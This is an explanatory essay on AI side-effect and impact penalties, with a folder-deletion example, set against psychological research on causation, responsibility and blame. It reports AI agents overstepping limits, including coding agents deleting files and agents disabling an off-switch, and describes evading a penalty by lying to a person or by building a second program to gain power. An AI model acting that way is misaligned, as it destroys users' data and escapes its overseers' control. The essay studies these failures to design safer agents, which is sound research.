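# Do formal side-effect measures match human judgments of who caused harm?

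## What is being compared: impact formulas and people's ratings

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Since about 2016, computer scientists have proposed formulas that score such changes so that designers can train agents to avoid them. Psychologists, for different purposes, have asked people to judge who caused a harm, who was responsible for it and who deserves blame. The formulas' scores probably match people's judgments about simple damage, but are likely to differ from them in more complicated cases. Any differences would matter in practice because designers can also train an agent on people's ratings of its conduct, and that agent might learn to avoid different things from one trained on a formula.

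### Why an agent does damage that nobody told it to avoid

In this literature, an agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that chooses one action after another. The state is a description of the agent's surroundings at a given moment. For a program on a server, it includes which files exist, which jobs are waiting to run, and who has access to what. Each action, along with anything else that happens, changes the state. The reward is a number the designer assigns to states or actions. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time.

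Side effects arise from what a reward leaves out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward a designer should write into two parts, one for the task and one for everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer has been thinking about the task. A designer who wants old log files cleared can write a reward for clearing them, but to cover everything else she would have to mention the database, the backups, her colleagues' unfinished work and so on, with no obvious place to stop. Whatever she forgets carries a reward of zero, so if wiping the disk clears the logs slightly faster, nothing in the reward discourages the agent from doing it. Lindner and colleagues use "side effect" only for damage that would remain even if the agent maximized its reward perfectly, so better training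 would not prevent it.

Coding agents have made the problem familiar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that orders such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. That seems more like an execution error than the result of a badly written reward. Other behaviour fits the account of Lindner and colleagues better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and attributed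 this partly to "interpreting user instructions too permissively", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Designers can deal with particular kinds of damage one at a time. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits by the user, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and reinforced the model for leaving those edits alone. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on destructive actions cut them to a sixth of the number under outcome-only training. The agent also issued more productive commands than before, so the drop was not simply due to it doing less. But the design procedure in *RLVP* starts from a concrete action that a checker can verify, so somebody must think of the action beforehand.

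With a general formula for impact, a designer would not have to list the side effects to avoid. Lindner and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work that people have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the missing part of the reward. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, illustrate the goal with a puzzle of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate "and do nothing else". Impact researchers are trying to define that last condition exactly.

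### A number computed from a model of the world

Naiff and Goel argue that measuring how much an action mattered requires a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a way of predicting what the action will do. The default world is called the baseline, and the deviation measure is the formula that turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The designer scales this number and subtracts it from the agent's reward as an impact penalty.

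Most proposals use inaction as the baseline. They give the agent a "do nothing" action, which can be an empty output for a program that writes text or commands, and ask what state would have followed. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of such agents, contains a version for office software. It lists things that matter outside the agent, including financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions, and excludes the agent's private reasoning. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the chances of what happens next to any listed item and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo the change by itself.

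Working out "what would have followed" requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates this with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns; each is otherwise 0. The equation is FF = max(L, MD) if either source is enough to start the fire, and FF = min(L, MD) if the wood is so wet that the fire needs both. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces whatever determined MD with the value 0, keeps the other equations, and recalculates FF.

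We can use that procedure to state the oldest test of causation, but-for dependence, which courts still use. An outcome depends on an act in this sense if it would not have happened without the act. Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist drops his match. If the wood is wet, there is no fire when MD is set to 0, so the fire depends on the match. If the wood is dry, the lightning burns the forest anyway, so the fire does not depend on the match.

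All such answers depend on the model. Halpern regards this as a virtue because people who accept the same definition of a cause but disagree about which variables belong in the model at least know what they are arguing about. It is also a burden for a designer, since someone has to supply the variables.

### A rating given by people

Participants in an experiment read a short story or watch a short scene, then answer questions, usually by placing a slider between 0 and 100.

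In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a man who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the man and the AI separately on how far each caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each, which is a graded form of the but-for test. The average causal rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the man. Ratings of the man varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

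Animated scenes allow a closer comparison with a formula, because experimenters can build them from the same states, actions and rewards that computer scientists use. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg used scenes in which a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, while a blue figure, who can move boxes, clears the way or blocks it. Separate groups each judged one thing: what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was for the result. The researchers could then test whether one group's answers predicted another's.

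A formula always gives the same number for the same model and inputs, whereas a rating is usually an average over people who disagree and who each fill in whatever the story leaves out. People have the advantage of not needing a designer to define "do nothing". When Wu and colleagues ask what would have happened without blue, participants imagine the scene without blue and how red would do in it.

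### Cause, responsibility and blame

Psychologists distinguish between causing an outcome, being responsible for it and being to blame for it. A person causes an outcome if their conduct brings it about. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual theory, in which responsibility presupposes a causal part in the event and also depends on how much control the person had, whether anyone coerced them, and whether they could have known. Blame adds the question of whether the person deserves moral criticism, given any justifications and excuses. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but may bear little responsibility for it, and a surgeon is responsible for a patient's scar but isn't blamed for it.

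Halpern defines cause, responsibility and blame more narrowly, in terms of a causal model. An act either is a cause or is not. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act in the but-for sense. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. In Halpern's example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

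A degree of responsibility of 1 differs from a responsibility rating of 100, because Halpern's fraction leaves out control and coercion. *Responsibility and blame*, which discusses the same definitions, gives the example of a child who kills his father with a gun. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may well be 0, and few people would rate his responsibility at 100. The same work notes that people often use "responsibility" and "blame" interchangeably, so a participant who reads "how responsible?" may answer a question about blame.

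People's ratings depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, described a sculpture student who welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Versions of the story differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought she would, and whether the hand got burned. Some participants answered "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?" and others "How much blame does [agent] deserve?", both on a scale from 1 to 7. Across this story and seven others, whether harm occurred accounted for 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% of the variation in blame ratings.

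Causal ratings and blame ratings also differ. In another version of the bank story, Carro and Lagnado had the user explicitly order the hacking. Participants gave the AI an average of 62 for causality and 47 for blame, and the user 82 for causality and 87 for blame. Yet they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so the but-for question alone didn't distinguish the two.

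### One folder, five cases

The comparison will use a single example, in which a software agent works on a server that holds one valuable folder, which has no backup. The agent's task is unrelated to the folder. In some cases, a scheduled job (a small program set to run at a fixed time) is going to delete the folder. A "step" is one turn at which the agent can act.

1. The agent deletes the folder.
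2. The agent sees that the scheduled job will delete the folder, and does nothing.
3. The agent deletes the folder n steps before the scheduled job would have done so.
4. Two agents delete the folder at the same moment, and either deletion would have been enough.
5. The agent cancels the scheduled job, and the folder survives.

The example is simple but realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server and the finished season of a series.

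Case 1 is ordinary damage, because the loss would not have happened without the agent's deletion. Case 2 is an omission, because the agent could have prevented the outcome by cancelling the job but didn't. In case 5 the agent does cancel the job, which changes the outcome for the better.

Case 3 is preemption, in which one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. In the standard example, which Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done the same just afterward. Intuitively, Suzy caused the bottle to break, although it would have broken without her. Unlike the bottle example, Case 3 includes a number, n, that affects how much use of the folder the owner loses through the agent's haste. The owner loses almost none if n is a few seconds, but a great deal if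 n is a year.

Case 4 is an example of overdetermination, in which two or more events each suffice for the outcome and all of them take effect. The folder would still be gone if only one agent had deleted it, so neither agent counts as a cause under the but-for test. The dry forest with both lightning and a match has the same structure.

Cases 3 and 4 are identical in a crude causal model whose only variables are whether each deletion command runs and whether the folder is gone in the end. Both reduce to the max equation with two 1s as inputs. Halpern solves this problem in the bottle example by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equivalent here would be a variable for which command ran while the folder still existed.

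There are three views of these cases. Computer scientists who design impact penalties treat impact as change relative to inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual method as penalising departures from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Others hold that harm is actual causation measured against a default, so we must ask both what brought about the outcome and what the victim could normally expect or was owed. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of welfare, while *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a default action. The psychological view is that people judge by a combination of the difference an agent made, its intention, and the norms it kept or broke.

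## The view that impact is change relative to inaction

On this view, an agent's impact is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d

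Here r is the task reward for the agent's latest action and d is the deviation measure. The designer chooses β, a positive number that sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

Subtracting the penalty from the task reward lets an agent take an irreversible action when the reward for it is large enough. If the designer instead forbade all irreversible actions, an agent whose task is to make an omelette could never break an egg. Suppose another agent is crossing a room and can save a second by walking through a vase. With a moderate β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a second, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette. Because d does not distinguish intended effects from unintended ones, the eggs and the vase differ only in how much reward the agent would give up by leaving them whole.

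### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a sushi restaurant in a gridworld, a simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer has eaten, the world no longer matches its starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. This gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

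The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the sushi alone. The baseline causes trouble when a different belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the measure penalizes the agent at every step that the vase stays whole. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, where an agent undoes the results of its own actions to bring the world closer to the baseline.

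*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. In the restaurant, doing nothing for one step leaves the sushi on its way to the customer, so the agent is penalized only if it disturbs the dish. With the vase, the agent may be penalized once for taking it off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so putting it back would bring a new penalty. The stepwise baseline therefore prevents both interference and offsetting in these examples.

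A comparison one step ahead, however, misses delayed effects. Suppose the server agent schedules a job that will delete the folder in a week. Immediately afterward, the folder exists whether or not the agent scheduled the job. A week later, the folder would disappear even if the agent did nothing at that point, so the baseline already includes the deletion. Both research groups handle this with inaction rollouts, which use a model of the world to simulate what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more. The formula then compares the two futures. The folder disappears in one and survives in the other, so the agent is penalized when it schedules the job. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later times and give distant ones less weight.

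Lindner and colleagues use a jump to illustrate a problem with rollouts. The rollout includes the takeoff but assumes that the agent does nothing afterward, so the agent is penalized for a fall even if it would have landed safely. They suggest using the agent's actual plan in the rollout.

### Three deviation measures

Suppose the designer has picked a baseline state, s′, and the agent is in state s. The unreachability measure gives the difficulty of getting from s to s′:

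d = 1 − R(s; s′)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It equals the largest average value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes slower routes count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching y, so only irreversible changes carry a penalty.

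The weakness of unreachability is that it gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that must make one irreversible change to complete its task therefore gets no further penalty for making others.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

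S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state x in S, the formula measures how much less reachable x is from the actual state than from the baseline. The max sets any gain in reachability to zero, so only losses count. Dividing the sum of these losses by |S| gives the average loss.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each describing something the agent could pursue but isn't pursuing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

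Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and the sum is over the auxiliary goals i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i, with later reward counting for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and multiply it by λ, which has the same role as β.

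The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at useful things. Turner and colleagues counted gains because they were thinking of an agent about to be shut down. Once it is off, it can't achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so disabling the off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for disabling the switch.

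In Case 1 of the folder example, the agent deletes the folder. The only auxiliary goal here is opening the folder, which has an attainable value of 1 while the folder exists and 0 once it is gone. Deleting the folder instead of doing nothing therefore gives a penalty of |0 − 1| = 1. The divisor is also 1. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the agent loses 0.67 in reward, so deleting the folder is worthwhile only if it brings in more than that. This fits the ordinary judgment that the agent did the damage.

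But the size of the penalty depends on what other goals are on the designer's list. If we add nine goals unrelated to the folder, each with an attainable value of 1 whatever the agent does, the sum is still 1 but the divisor rises to 10, so the agent now loses only 0.067.

Relative reachability has a different peculiarity, which is that each further loss can add less to the penalty. Suppose the server's state varies only in which folders exist, and the agent can delete folders but can't restore them. With γ at 1, deleting one folder puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Deleting a second brings the total to 3/4, and a third brings it to 7/8. More damage does mean a larger penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but the tenth folder adds less than a thousandth, even though its owner would presumably mind as much as the owner of the first.

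### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the unwanted behaviour.

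With the starting state as baseline, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Unreachability avoided this only because no action could bring back the starting state, so the penalty was always 1. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted relative reachability did not, as long as it counted only losses of reachability, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset. Unreachability scored 0 on the box with every baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, relative reachability and attainable utility did best overall with the stepwise baseline.

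An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. So the penalties solved the box problem, but badly chosen ones caused most of the interference and offsetting.

Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, changing one part of their method at a time to see what each part contributed. They used five gridworlds. In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, and in Damage, it should not bump into a person walking up and down. Correction tests whether the agent disables its off-switch, and Offset is a version of the vase belt. In Interference, the agent should not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

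| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, learned without a model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
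| Relative reachability, original version | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the full version passed all five. The original version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, as their method does. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

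The most surprising result was that five auxiliary goals, which Turner and colleagues generated at random, were enough to prevent the side effect in Options, although none of them described it. Apparently an action that ruins one goal in a gridworld tends to ruin many others, but whether this would hold elsewhere is less clear. Except for the two that learned without a model, the agents in the table planned with perfect models of very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that exact relative reachability, which compares all pairs of states, is impractical in larger worlds.

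### Doubts about the stepwise baseline

By 2020, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. An inaction rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door, even though doing so would be a desirable kind of offsetting.

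The 2020 paper therefore recommends measuring impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the task reward could then prevent bad offsetting. If the agent were rewarded for every step in which the vase was whole, rather than only once for taking it off the belt, it would have no reason to put it back.

Lindner and colleagues make three objections to that solution. A reward large enough to make the agent protect the task's results may also lead it to ignore their harmful consequences. Many tasks have no clear point of completion at which the reward could begin. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, added that the point of a task is often what people do with the result. For example, a cure for cancer matters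 because people live longer and do things with the extra years, and no designer could list all of that in a reward. Krakovna replied that she had no good answer and regarded the choice of baseline as an open problem.

Inaction can also be a poor standard in itself. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent driving on such a road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

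### What recent work has kept

Recent researchers have mostly kept the subtraction but changed what they subtract. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original approach. Its gridworld is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has a side-effect penalty calculated from random rewards, much like attainable utility, and a separate bonus for improving others' situations.

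In one version, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it smashed the vat to take the shortcut. When Tong and colleagues added the side-effect penalty alone, the vat survived 99.7% of the time and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The penalty worked as intended, but most people would condemn the agent for leaving the person inside. With the bonus as well, the rescue rate was 99.8%.

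In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility to language models. They say the original method requires the designer to calculate the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to choose λ. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. λ automatically rises after a violation and falls after safe actions, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a target the user sets.

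Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games with human annotations of ethical violations. In one game, an agent without the penalty committed avoidable violations on 21.5% of its moves and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. A target of 5% cut violations to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. These games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. This compares the agent's conduct with good behaviour rather than with inaction.

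*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar substitution, replacing the measure of change with a measure of harm. It uses the form r − β · d, where r is the outcome and d is a harm rate measured against a reference action. The designer can specify that action or take it from an existing policy.

Researchers studying agents that use software tools have gone back to asking whether an action is reversible. *POLAR* (2026) scores a tool call by how well later calls could repair it. The call gets full credit if another call exactly reverses it, partial credit if another call compensates at some loss, and none if it irreversibly uses something up or has an effect outside the system. Deleting the folder in case 1 would score zero, since there is no backup. But *POLAR*'s scoring rule doesn't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, which is the part of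 the older penalties that most resembles a judgment of causation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes, cites relative reachability, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions it as background.

### A brake, not a verdict

Defenders of an impact penalty have a good case that it need not match people's judgments of blame, because it was never meant to.

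One argument for the penalty is that it doesn't need a list of human values. Krakovna and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that side effects matter because someone may later want to do other things in the same place. A designer who can't say what those things will be can still ask the agent to preserve as many options as possible. On AXRP, Krakovna called this a minimal form of value alignment, in which the agent may not do exactly what people want but should at least avoid catastrophes.

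Timing also matters, because the agent can calculate the penalty from its predictions while it is still choosing what to do, whereas blame usually comes after the folder is gone. By then, blame doesn't help the owner much if there is no backup. Turner and colleagues think of design as a repeated process in which people see what the agent does and correct its reward. The penalty is meant to ensure that people can recover from the agent's early mistakes.

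Most importantly, a penalty restrains the agent rather than judging its guilt. An excessive penalty only makes the agent too cautious, whereas an unjust verdict wrongs somebody. Naiff and Goel argue that this makes impact easier to learn from people than value, because overestimating impact is fairly safe and the measure has to be accurate only for the low-impact actions that the agent will actually take. They also expect people to agree more about impact than about value, since supporters and opponents of an invasion would both call it impactful. Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designer's degree of suspicion that the task reward is wrong, which has nothing to do with guilt. Lindner and colleagues suggest that, instead of being deducted from the reward, a high penalty could signal the agent to consult its designer.

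If the owner asks the agent to delete the folder, the penalty is still 1, although nobody would blame the agent. The penalty is correct, but the reward for doing as the owner asked has to be larger.

This defence works much better for penalties that are too high than for penalties that are too low. A penalty meant to restrain an agent fails to do so when it is too low, whether or not it should also match human judgments of who caused harm. The agent that left a person in the vat received no penalty for doing so, and neither would an agent that let the scheduled job delete the folder in case 2.

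The designers of these penalties also make some claims about what an agent caused. The 2020 paper says that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that "the agent does not cause these outcomes", so they aren't side effects. The baseline is supposed to filter out whatever the agent didn't cause, and it does so with the but-for test, which checks whether the outcome would have occurred anyway. Philosophers have long maintained that this test is a poor guide to causation in some cases. If they are right, the baseline will filter out the wrong things by its designers' own standard.

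### Clinginess

Deciding what an agent caused is especially hard when its effects pass through other people's choices. Suppose the server agent truthfully answers a colleague's question about disk space, and she decides to delete a folder she would otherwise have kept. With the inaction baseline and a good model of the colleague, the agent is penalized for the deletion. It therefore has a reason not to answer, or to answer and then lock the folder. An agent that is penalized for every later consequence of its actions has a reason to control everyone it has influenced. Impact researchers call this clinginess, and interference with the sushi is a simple form of it.

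The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent only for its own effects. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow people to respond to what the agent does. Once the agent has answered, the colleague's next move would happen even if the agent did nothing more, so the baseline includes it and the agent has no reason to lock the folder.

But an agent that would benefit from the folder's disappearance might falsely tell the colleague that nobody needs it. If the agent's rollouts leave out human reactions, her deleting the folder adds nothing to its penalty, so it can do damage through other people without being penalized. If the rollouts include human reactions, the agent is penalized for the lie, but it is also penalized for the honest answer. To penalize only the lie, the designer must specify which consequences of other people's choices count as the agent's own effects. People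 make that distinction using ideas such as deception, coercion and free choice, none of which appears in r − β · d.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues formally defined interference, based on the idea that an agent with no task should have no reason to do anything. They set the task reward to zero, which leaves only the part of the reward concerned with side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy.

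In worlds without chance, their own method satisfies this condition and creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only tasks that a reference agent starting from the baseline could also achieve. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so no future task involving the sushi counts, and the agent gains nothing by saving it.

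Comparing an outcome with inaction is harder when chance is involved. Krakovna's example on AXRP is a person who has a 10% probability of coming in and eating the sushi. If the person would have come, the agent shouldn't save the sushi, and if not, it shouldn't destroy it. The comparison must use what would have happened on that particular occasion, because an average over both possibilities is wrong in either case. A simulation can reproduce that outcome by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna did not know how to do this in the real world.

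Any measure of what the agent itself can do also has a loophole. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent penalized for gaining power could build a second program and let that gain power instead. The agent's own abilities stay the same, so its penalty can stay small. Persuading a person to act for it would have a similar effect. A measure based directly on the state of the world would be harder to evade in this way, but someone would have to choose which features of the world to track.

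### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pressed the broadest objection to impact measures, which concerns which features to track. He doubts that a measure can be objective, safe and useful at the same time. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one lets the agent accomplish something.

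A designer can easily achieve any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness. If the task reward can never exceed 1, a penalty of 2 on everything except inaction is objective and perfectly safe, but the agent never does anything. Problems appear when the designer relaxes the penalty enough to permit useful work. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Raising the penalty's weight, β, shuts down the plant, and lowering it leaves the risk of toxic waste, so no value of β gives the right result.

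Purely physical measures do even worse. In an example that Naiff and Goel repeat, an AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will disturb the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of matter displaced, this is far more important than killing everyone. Filan raised a similar problem on AXRP. A butterfly's wings may change all of next year's weather, and an AI might deliberately steer a hurricane into a city. These seem to differ mostly in that people care about the hurricane.

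Reachability and attainable utility are less crude, because they measure what an agent could still do. But they also depend on the designer's choices. Relative reachability counts every state equally, so the measured impact changes with how finely the designer divides the world into states. Attainable utility depends on the list of goals, as the nine irrelevant goals in the folder example showed. Random goals worked in gridworlds, but the kinds of damage there differed little from one another, so this is only weak evidence against Shah's objection.

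Krakovna agreed with Shah, telling AXRP that a measure that ignores values entirely probably can't be useful. But she thought a measure could take human preferences into account, by using them to determine how it represents the world or how much weight it gives to different options. She was less sure why anyone who must learn human preferences anyway should also use a separate impact measure. She tentatively suggested that a reward with a distinct part for low impact would be easier for people to inspect and understand. Naiff and Goel would add that the designer needs only rough knowledge of what matters to people, and can err on the side of caution.

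I find this reply reasonable, but it gives up much of the original attraction of a formula.

Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested in their 2018 paper weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. The weights would reflect people's views about which losses matter, so losing a valuable folder would count for more than losing an empty one. People's views about who caused a loss would still have no effect, because the formula would determine that by comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing.

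## The view that harm is actual causation measured against a default

An impact penalty for deleting a folder is the same whether the owner needs the folder or asked the agent to delete it. A measure of harm has to distinguish these cases, because the deletion harms the owner only if it leaves her worse off. The measure therefore has to score how well off she is and compare that score with a baseline.

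Much of the work on harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone who would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this more exactly, saying that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the closest one differs least from what actually happened.

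This is the but-for test applied to welfare, and philosophers have criticized it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to five serious objections, one of which is that the account seems to leave little room for an act that both benefits and harms a person. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes replacing the account with one based on an event's negative influence on well-being. Ben Bradley would abandon the concept of harm altogether, calling it "a Frankensteinian jumble". Two groups of computer scientists have instead tried to repair the account with causal models, but they disagree about how.

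### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. When the possible outcomes can be listed, their formula is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the agent's action, x is the circumstances the action could not affect, and y is the outcome. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome that might have followed it. P(y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. U is utility, a number for how much the affected person values a result. The sum is over all possible y*. Taking the maximum with zero counts only alternatives better than the actual outcome, so the harm is zero, not negative, if the default action would have left the person worse off.

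If the default action is doing nothing, this measure of harm resembles an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. But it counts only losses of welfare, and it uses the actual outcome as evidence about what would have happened on that occasion. Krakovna wanted this comparison for the case of the person who might or might not come in and eat the sushi.

Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit, b. For any pair of outcomes, at least one of harm and benefit is zero, and benefit minus harm is just the difference in utility. Averaging over everything that might happen gives the harm-benefit theorem:

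E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

E stands for expected value. The theorem implies that an agent maximizing expected utility will accept an extra unit of harm for an extra unit of benefit. To make the agent more reluctant to accept harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximize U − λh, which has the same form as r − β · d. They call λ the agent's harm aversion. With λ at 10, it takes 11 units of expected benefit to offset each unit of expected harm.

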